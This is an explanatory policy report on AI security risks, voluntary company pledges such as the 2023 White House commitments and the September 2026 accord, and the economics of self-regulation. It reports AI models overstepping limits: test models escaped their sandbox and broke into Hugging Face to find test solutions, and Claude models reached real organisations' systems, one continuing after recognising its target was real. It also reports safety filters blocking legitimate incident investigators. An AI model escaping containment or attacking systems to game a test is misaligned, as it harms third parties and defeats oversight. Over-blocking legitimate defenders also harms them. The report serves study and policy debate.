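# Government and public engagement on AI security: what can be added to company pledges

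## What AI security risks are, and why governments get involved

An AI security risk is the risk that someone will steal an AI system, attack it, or use it to attack others, or that the system itself will break into computers nobody meant it to enter. All four risks matter more with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because these models can now find and exploit flaws in real software with little human help.

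The companies that build these models have repeatedly promised governments that they will keep the models secure, most recently at the White House in September 2026, in the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (the September accord). A pledge like this is a public promise by a company, usually to a government, that no law or contract enforces. Whether governments need more than pledges depends on what the risks are in practice and whether companies already have good enough reasons to deal with them.

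### Theft of models

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and safeguards. In 2024 RAND, a research institute with long ties to US national security work, examined what it would take to protect weights. Its framework grades a developer's defences on five levels. A developer at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government, whom levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop.

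On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sit at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its own risk report in August, Anthropic had already said that its safeguards could not handle state attackers with previously unknown exploits, and that no frontier developer's could. So there is little dispute that the companies are vulnerable to states, although the exact grade is contested.

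A thief can also get much of a model's value without the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that China-based companies were systematically distilling US frontier models. Others steal access to a model. According to The Week's *AI arms race*, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating how a group of users had gained access through an outside vendor to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had given only to selected organisations. Stolen access is a smaller loss than stolen weights, because a developer can cut off access but cannot recall a copied file.

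### Attacks on AI systems

Some attacks target an AI model, the software around it or the company that runs it. In September 2026 three researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They did so within a bug-hunting programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). An attack on a system can also be a step towards theft. A month after the break-in, researchers at Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long session so that the model can continue it. The flaw let them move reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers, from one model to another. This might make it cheaper to distil a rival model (Townsend, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could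 Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, 2026).

Friendly researchers found both flaws. That establishes that OpenAI had serious holes, and leaves open how often hostile attackers find similar ones first.

### Misuse of models to attack others

Attackers can misuse an AI system without breaking into its developer, because they can be customers. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) summarises Anthropic's report on misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, suspected affiliates of the hacking group ShinyHunters breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions on their own, did nearly all the work. In about 34 hours, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate cloud environments.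 In another case, an attacker who started with a single stolen token took full control of a company's cloud environment in roughly three hours.

Anthropic concluded from these cases that smaller, less lucrative companies also become worth attacking if an AI agent does the work. Skilled hackers used to pick rich targets because each intrusion took scarce expert time. The mechanism is plausible, but the report covers only misuse that Anthropic caught on its own service. It doesn't measure misuse that Anthropic missed or that ran on other companies' models.

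### Agents that enter systems they were not meant to

Until July 2026 this danger was largely hypothetical. Then two developers disclosed real cases within ten days of each other.

OpenAI was testing several models, including an unreleased one, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' usual refusals to help with attacks so that it could measure their full ability, and it had built the test environment to keep them off the open internet. The models got out of that environment, inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models and datasets, probably held the solutions, and broke into its servers to get them. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and called the incident unprecedented.

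The break-in began on 11 July and Hugging Face shut the intruder out two days later, according to the timeline in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. On 16 July the company published its own account and said it had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but it did not yet know whose model was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July. A week later it added that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. Another company, Modal Labs, said that the agent had accessed its systems too, as Fortune (2026) confirmed.

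Safeguards against misuse also hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. When staff tried to analyse it with commercial frontier models, the models' filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems. These six runs made up three separate incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. Anthropic had told the models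 that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a connection was open. In the most serious incident a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. Another considered the possibility but decided that its target wasn't real. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic was rightly cautious about reading a trend into this, since three uncontrolled incidents can't establish one. It also found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of training. Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but developers run so many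 tests that it still produced three break-ins.

### Why companies acting alone may do too little

One reason is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. Economists call this an externality. Suppose a security measure costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion breach by one percentage point. It saves $10 million a year on average, so it is worth having. But if the developer would bear only a fifth of the damage, the measure saves the developer only $2 million a year, and a developer that considers only its own finances will not buy it. The July incidents partly fit this pattern. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials because of a test it stood to gain nothing from.

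Security also slows research, and developers value research speed more than money. OpenAI accepted stricter controls after the incident "at the cost of research velocity", which is a serious disadvantage in a race between companies. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an earlier talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, said that reaching RAND's level 5 would take perhaps five years of research and a massive investment, and argued that this leaves companies with the wrong incentives. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks, and that governments should require more of them. These arguments from incentives and particular incidents make underinvestment likely, but they don't measure how large the shortfall is.

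The second reason is that outsiders cannot see how secure a developer is. A business choosing between two AI providers can compare price and speed, but it has no practical way to compare how well each guards its weights or contains its tests. A developer therefore wins few customers by spending more on security. In the dispute over the RAND grades, the assessors had no inside access and the company, which did, has an interest in the answer, so a reader of the news can't settle the matter. Even Anthropic did not discover its own incidents until late July, though the earliest dated from April, and the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

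There is also a reasonable case for leaving security to the developers. They know their systems best. Only OpenAI could match the intruder at Hugging Face to its own models with certainty, and only Anthropic held the 141,006 transcripts. Developers also lose money and reputation when they fail, which gives them a reason to act on their own. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble and published its findings a week later, without a law enforcement agency having to ask.

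This argument is strong on who should do the work, since a government would probably design a developer's test environments worse than the developer would. It is weaker on how much work gets done, because a developer's reputation suffers only from failures that people hear about. Anthropic began its search after the embarrassment of a competitor, OpenAI, became public. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Anthropic might still not have found the April break-ins in its logs.

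### The federal bodies involved

The US government also has a stake in AI security because it is a target itself. According to Chomsky in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the National Security Agency had reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 model entered almost all of the agency's cyber systems within hours during controlled tests. Warner's account is second-hand, and the public cannot examine the tests.

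By then the government had begun to intervene. DW reported that President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful models in June 2026, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 3 August, days after the two disclosures, a White House official said the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking ability (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Some lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

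Five bodies do most of the work:

- **CAISSI** is the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISI in June 2025, before its latest renaming. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it industry's main contact in government, with the job of reaching voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations.
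- **NIST**, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISSI's parent and develops technical standards and guidelines.
- **The National Security Agency (NSA)** gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026 it also designates "covered frontier models", those with advanced cyber capabilities.
- **CISA**, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps civilian agencies and the operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure to defend themselves.
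- **The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** enforces consumer protection law, including the ban on misleading claims.

### Telling the options apart

A developer might pledge at a White House ceremony to report serious break-ins within three days. If it broke that pledge, it would face some embarrassment.

Engagement is a continuing exchange of information, access or advice between the government and developers, researchers or the public. For example, CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic gave US and British government researchers access to their models, training data and classifiers (the filters that detect harmful requests) so that the researchers could test how well the systems resist attack. Engagement can be as voluntary as a pledge, but it differs in that someone outside the company learns something.

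If the developer puts the three-day promise in its terms of service, advertising or a product label, it has made a consumer-facing commitment. Customers may rely on it, and a false one can count as a deceptive practice, which US consumer law defines as a material claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Under binding regulation, a law sets the deadline whether or not the company agrees, and an authority can check compliance and penalise a breach.

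Labels settle little, since a weak law can achieve less than a well-run voluntary programme. Five questions get closer to what an option will actually do:

- **Who is covered?** Anthropic's incidents took place in a contractor's test environment, and the intruders who reached Mythos Preview came in through a vendor. A measure that binds only developers could miss both.
- **What information moves, and to whom?** Hugging Face went public without knowing whose model had attacked it. A report that reaches only a government office would not have helped its engineers unless the office passed it on.
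- **Who checks?** The developer, an assessor it pays and a government laboratory differ in independence. They also differ in access, and an independent assessor who cannot look inside may be of limited use.
- **What follows a breach?** The answer may be nothing, bad publicity, the loss of a contract or a fine. The penalty also has to be large enough to matter to a company of OpenAI's size.
- **How fast can it change?** The administration took about two months to get from the June order to finished test plans, which is quick for a government. Within those two months OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and was also testing a more capable research prototype, which it never meant to release. Speed has a drawback as well, because an arrangement that officials can revise in weeks is one they can also drop in weeks.

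## Company pledges and how well they have been kept

The White House collected its first major set of AI pledges in 2023. The first seven signatories, announced on 21 July, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Associated Press, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards*, 2023). Eight more companies signed in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight promises.

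### The 2023 commitments

Two of the eight promises concern security, and the list below quotes their key phrases from the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The companies promised to:

1. test their models for dangerous behaviour, using both their own staff and outside experts (a practice known as red-teaming)
2. share information with other companies and with governments about risks, dangerous new capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards
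3. pay for "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for their "proprietary and unreleased model weights"
4. "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities"
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example through watermarks
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and what they are suitable for
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
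8. build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges

The promise about weights specifically required a company to limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". Nobody defined "appropriately", so a company could have read the phrase as requiring almost any of the five security levels that RAND later published in 2024.

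The fourth promise is easier to check because a company either rewards outsiders for reporting flaws in its AI systems or doesn't. The signatories had in mind schemes like OpenAI's bug-hunting programme, under which Hacktron broke into the company in September 2026.

These promises covered fewer models than they appear to. In the July version, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, promises that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among its examples of that frontier, so the promise to protect weights covered no model that had been released when the companies signed. A company that trailed the leaders might never have built a model the promises covered. The September version replaced the industry frontier with each company's own best model, which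 extended the promises to companies that trailed but still excluded each company's existing flagship.

Taken literally, the promise therefore allowed a company to leave the weights of its best existing model unguarded. Probably no company read it that way, since the weights were very valuable to their owner. But to the extent that companies guarded existing weights for that reason, the promise added little to what they already had reason to do.

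In July 2023 the Biden administration called the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

A second set followed in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. These cover risk management, accountability and transparency. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu, the Chinese developer now known as Z.ai. This summary comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 conference paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues that is also the most thorough check on whether companies kept their 2023 promises.

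### What the companies could show

The eight promises are too loose to score as written, so Wang and colleagues broke them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House's own wording. The promise about model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, an insider threat programme, and limits on which staff have access. For each of the 16 signatories, the team collected what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two team members independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

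The average score was 54%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The overall average of 54% somewhat overstates how well the companies have kept their pledges. They averaged 92.2% on watermarking, in many cases because they make no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall average drops to just under 50%.

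Companies scored much lower on security. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but this must be an error, because the average can't exceed 20.8% if eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34.4%, and eight companies scored zero.

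These zeros mean different things. A company scored zero when the team found no adequate public evidence, but only the sixth promise required companies to publish anything. Silence is fairly strong evidence that a company has no bug bounty, because a bounty nobody has heard of attracts no reports. It is much weaker evidence that a company fails to protect its model weights, because describing the protections in detail would help a thief. Some of the eleven also had little to protect, since several signatories largely do not develop models and Meta had published the weights of its main models for anyone to download.

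Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though. At least one company met each of the three weight indicators in public, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much harm. Only Anthropic mentioned an insider threat programme, and a thief would learn almost nothing from knowing that one exists.

A high score is also ambiguous. OpenAI scored best overall and joint best on weights, but the grade the Financial Times later reported still put it within reach of state hackers. The rubric measures how well a company documents that it keeps its promises, and a company can do that well and still have weak security.

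It is also hard to tell how much the pledges changed companies' behaviour. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the September group. Two extra months can't account for much of the gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Similarly, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. If Wang and colleagues are right, much of the behaviour that earned points would have happened without any pledge. Nobody scored the same companies before they signed, or scored comparable companies that never signed, so the study can't settle this.

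An earlier check used a different method and found a similar pattern. A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. She found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on information sharing, public reporting and reporting by outsiders. Both checks found weak results on reporting by outsiders, so the rubric probably doesn't explain that finding.

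The companies' own progress reports are a poor substitute for either check. Meta cited material it had published about its models as evidence that it had kept its promise to share information, but publishing was a separate promise. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic did better, with a web page that lists the steps it has taken on each promise.

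Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also wanted pledges to fit each company's role, and companies to give public proof of progress, such as a transparency report six months after signing. These are reasonable tests for the pledge that came next.

### The September accord

The July 2026 break-ins made AI security a political issue, and more disclosures followed. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by late September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case of Claude models entering outside systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed its own testing incident.

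On 29 September President Trump met AI executives at the White House and posted a two-page accord on Truth Social. He called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) also use in *AISN #83*. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, since Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to adopt the term.

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. Only five of the 16 companies from the 2023 pledges are on this list. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the original seven, are missing, and so is every developer outside the United States.

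Each company committed itself to four layers of controls. The fullest account of their wording is in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026):

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
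- **An internal team.** This team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** The auditor independently assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

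The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and allowed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The structure resembles how large companies check their accounts, with an internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of directors each reviewing the work of the one before. This is a real improvement on 2023, when the companies promised some outside testing of models but no outside check on whether they were keeping their pledges. An internal team with some authority could also matter. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in and that the company had ignored them.

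The weak point is the phrase "as intended", because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. This would not have mattered much in the July incidents, where the controls failed at their own purpose of keeping the models off the open internet. A competent auditor might have caught that. But if a developer designs its defences to stop criminals and not foreign intelligence services, an auditor could truthfully report that everything worked as intended even though a state could still steal the weights.

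The four layers do not mention model weights, so the accord is weaker on theft than the 2023 pledge. It is also no better tailored to each company, since Nvidia, whose main business is chips, takes on the same duties as Anthropic. The internal team and the auditor report to the board committee, and none of the layers provides for a report to the government or the public.

Duball reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Nobody announced a penalty for breaking the accord. Existing law still applies to the underlying conduct, and a company that makes false security claims to its customers may violate consumer law. In a California class action over the Hugging Face break-in, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI violated the state's computer fraud law. But that suit concerns a break-in, and if a company only failed to hire an auditor,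 it would not be obvious who had been harmed and could sue.

### The task force and its deadlines

A federal task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It first met on 15 October, according to WORLD's *Federal task force assembles to enforce AI safety accords* (2026). Despite the word "enforce" in that headline, the task force has no announced penalty to impose.

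It has at least produced dates. The accord itself contained none, but on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on a schedule, which the White House published that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines:

| What each company is to do | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
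| Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The schedule names SpaceX where the September signatories included xAI. The developer is the same: SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026.

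These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges were. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. However, the dates mostly cover setup. The auditors have to be in place by the end of December, but Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. The board review, which would bring their findings to people with power over management, is only an aim.

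The accord is more specific about dates than about definitions. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) pointed out that it names no auditors, so each company can choose its own and will presumably pay for the work. The schedule does not specify what a minimum standard must contain, and it requires companies to hire their auditors a month before the standards exist. That could work well if the auditors help write demanding standards, or badly if they spend January waiting to learn what to measure. Financial auditors, by contrast, work to published accounting rules, and investors can read their opinions.

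### The case for pledges

Some observers outside government and the industry welcomed the accord. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The general argument for pledges depends on four claims, each of which has some merit: that pledges are quick, that they can adapt, that developers understand their own systems best, and that legal duties would help China overtake the United States.

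Companies can sign pledges quickly. The September accord took a single meeting, while Congress remains deadlocked on AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that advances in AI had already made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete. A federal law may not arrive for years, so a pledge that gets auditors hired within about three months looks good by comparison.

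But companies that sign quickly do not always act quickly. Seventeen months after the first companies signed in 2023, eight of the 16 signatories could not show that they offered a bounty for flaws in their AI systems, which is about the simplest commitment on the list. Pledges may also make legislation less urgent. The Biden administration called its pledges a first step in 2023, and in 2026 Zuckerberg told reporters that the new accord "is a start". Congress did not follow up with legislation in the three years between. It might well have failed to act without the pledges, so its inaction is a reason to suspect that pledges displace laws, but not proof.

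Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than minimising legal risk, and use one approach across many countries. Pledges are also easy to amend, and the White House changed the scope of the 2023 pledges within two months.

The 2023 pledges left both the goal and the method open. Two careful scorers using the same rubric initially disagreed on 117 of 480 judgements, partly because the wording was so vague. A journalist or customer therefore has little chance of judging whether a company kept its promise. The fault lies in the drafting, since a voluntary promise can name a precise result and still leave the method open. Promises can also differ by company. In 2024, the White House gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations in a pledge on image-based sexual abuse.

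Trump relied on the third claim, industry knowledge, when he told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. That is a fair description of the models, but a developer knows much less about who is trying to steal from it. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argued that the federal government has abilities "no private company can replicate", including access to classified intelligence and secure computing facilities. A developer deciding whether to defend against a foreign intelligence service needs information that only governments hold. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published the blueprint on 2 June 2026. It had therefore proposed a federal framework that builds on state laws almost four months before it signed the accord.

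Knowledge inside a company also has to reach someone who will act on it. If the New York Times report is accurate, OpenAI had the relevant knowledge before July and did not use it. The accord's provision for outside auditors is a partial acknowledgement that the developers' own judgement is not enough.

The argument from competition with China is the hardest to assess. If a legal duty delays US models by months and Chinese developers face no such delay, the United States could lose ground and some influence over how safely anyone builds these systems. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Axios's Basu (2026) summed up the terms of the September meeting as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. Amodei, who has called for a slower pace, still spoke after the meeting of the need to "win safely".

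The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on the duty in question. A mandatory waiting period before release would plainly slow companies down. Guarding weights also takes time, but it protects the lead over China, because a rival that steals a model avoids the expense of training it. So on theft, competition with China is a reason for stricter requirements. Huang's remark after the meeting that there is "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" is also hard to reconcile with the argument. If he is right, requiring safety by law should not slow anyone down much.

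Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that race dynamics drive developers to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the American people, and that only legal liability, regulation and a change in those dynamics would reduce the harm. "Only" is probably too strong, but a race does undermine pledges, because a company that keeps an expensive promise falls behind a competitor that signed the same promise and ignored it. Without public proof, neither customers nor the government can tell the two apart. A federal law with real checks would reduce that disadvantage among US developers, but not relative to Chinese ones.

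## When voluntary programmes change what companies do

Governments and companies have signed hundreds of voluntary environmental agreements since the early 1990s. Economists have a fairly simple theory of when companies keep such agreements, and researchers have tested it by comparing companies that joined with similar ones that stayed out. The study of the 2023 AI pledges had no such comparison group, so other industries offer better evidence on whether a pledge changes behaviour.

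### The threat behind the agreement

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that offers a company a deal. If the company refuses, the legislature may pass a law. A company that cares only about money therefore accepts if the deal costs no more than the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that it passes. The condition appears in this form in *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides based on Charles Kolstad's environmental economics textbook. The slides also assume that a given improvement costs less under a deal than under a law, because the company can choose its own method.

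Companies also care about their reputation, and a second term can cover that. Write c for the cost of keeping a promise, p for the chance that breaking it leads to a law, and L for what the law would cost the company. Write q for the chance that outsiders catch the company breaking its promise, and R for the business and goodwill it would then lose. The company keeps the promise when

c < pL + qR

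Suppose keeping the promise would cost a company $10 million, the law would cost it $25 million, and nobody outside can check, so qR = 0. If p = 0.5, breaking the promise costs $12.5 million on average and the company complies, but if p = 0.2, the average falls to $5 million and it doesn't. The costs of keeping and breaking the promise are equal at p = 0.4. Better monitoring can substitute for a stronger threat. With p still at 0.2, a 30% chance of exposure and a reputational loss of $20 million would add $6 million to the average cost of breaking the promise. The total would then be $11 million, so the company would comply again.

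The value of p depends on how much the company's own conduct changes the chance of a law, not on how likely a law is overall. If Congress is certain to legislate whatever companies do, or certain not to, keeping the promise gives the company no protection and p is effectively zero.

Companies still sign agreements when the threat of legislation is weak. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in the working paper *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, showed that with a single company, some agreement always benefits both sides, but how much pollution it removes depends on the probability of legislation. In the example, a company facing a 20% chance of legislation would refuse a package of measures costing 10 and accept one costing 4. The government might be sensible to take that deal, since otherwise it has an 80% chance of getting nothing. Six AI companies signed the September accord while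 Congress was deadlocked, but this is no evidence that the accord demands much of them, and if anything the theory predicts that it demands little.

### Free-riding

A law would apply to all six companies regardless of which one provoked it. Each therefore has a reason to free-ride by letting the others do the expensive work that prevents the law.

In a version of the illustrative example with six identical companies, the chance of a law is 0.5 if all six break their promises and zero if all six keep them, and each company accounts for a sixth of the difference. One company's breach therefore raises the chance of a law by about 8 percentage points, which adds about 2 to that company's expected loss. Keeping the promise costs 10, so the company breaks it. The others reason the same way, and each ends up with an expected loss of 12.5, when each would have spent 10 if all six had kept their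 promises.

A threat with different terms can change this. If the government credibly warns that a breach by any one company will create the full 50% chance of a law, each company's choice determines whether they all face that chance, as long as the others comply. Complying then becomes worthwhile again. But it is hard to make such a warning credible when the government can't be sure that Congress will act.

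Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that an agreement can succeed despite free-riding. In their simplest example, two identical companies each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to cut the total from 20 to 16, and will tax both companies at $4 a unit if they don't achieve this voluntarily. Companies that participate share the cut equally. The table gives each company's profit in dollars, with company 1 first.

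| | Company 2 participates | Company 2 refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company 1 participates** | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| **Company 1 refuses** | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

If company 2 participates, company 1 does better by refusing (100 against 96). If company 2 refuses, company 1 does better by participating (84 against 64), because otherwise both pay the tax. In the stable outcome, one company makes the entire cut and the other makes none. The industry still meets its target, but at a higher total cost than if they had shared the cut.

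A tougher target makes this outcome fragile. If the total must fall to 12, a company that participates alone earns 36, the same as it would under the tax, so both companies refusing is also a stable outcome. At a target of 11, the same formulas imply that neither company participates.

The reassuring part of this result also depends on one company being able to cut pollution on another's behalf, which companies mostly can't do with security. If Anthropic guarded its weights perfectly, a thief could still steal Google's, so an AI security agreement in which half the companies free-ride fails for that half.

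### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The best-studied test of self-regulation comes from the US chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later the main US trade association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme contained more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the first major study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

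That study was King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their toxic emissions. Between 130 and 160 of these companies were members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and tracked whether companies improved relative to that estimate.

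Members improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test, which in effect measured whether companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference was not statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left in those years. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it had not made them better. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a report on members' progress alone would have made the programme look very successful.

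Comparisons like this suffer from selection bias because companies choose whether to join, and whatever made them join may also affect their later emissions. King and Lenox found that dirtier companies were more likely to be members. If they joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, the comparison makes the programme look worse than it was. A programme can also look better than it is if it attracts companies that were about to improve anyway. The second bias seems more likely for the 2023 AI pledges, because the first companies to sign already had practices that fitted the promises.

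Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed the problem with instrumental variables. The method requires something that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant being studied. They used the characteristics of the company's other plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. Researchers can then use the influence of the New Jersey pressure on Dow's decision to join to estimate how membership affected pollution in Louisiana. The method fails if cleaning up one plant teaches the company how to clean up the other.

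Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Average pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. I would put more weight on the absence of any benefit than on the exact figure, because the study's draft, which used a smaller sample, also found no average reduction but found increases of 7–9% in pollution per employee in only some versions of the analysis.

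The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. When they used propensity score matching, which pairs each member with a non-member that looked equally likely to join, they estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter as many. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

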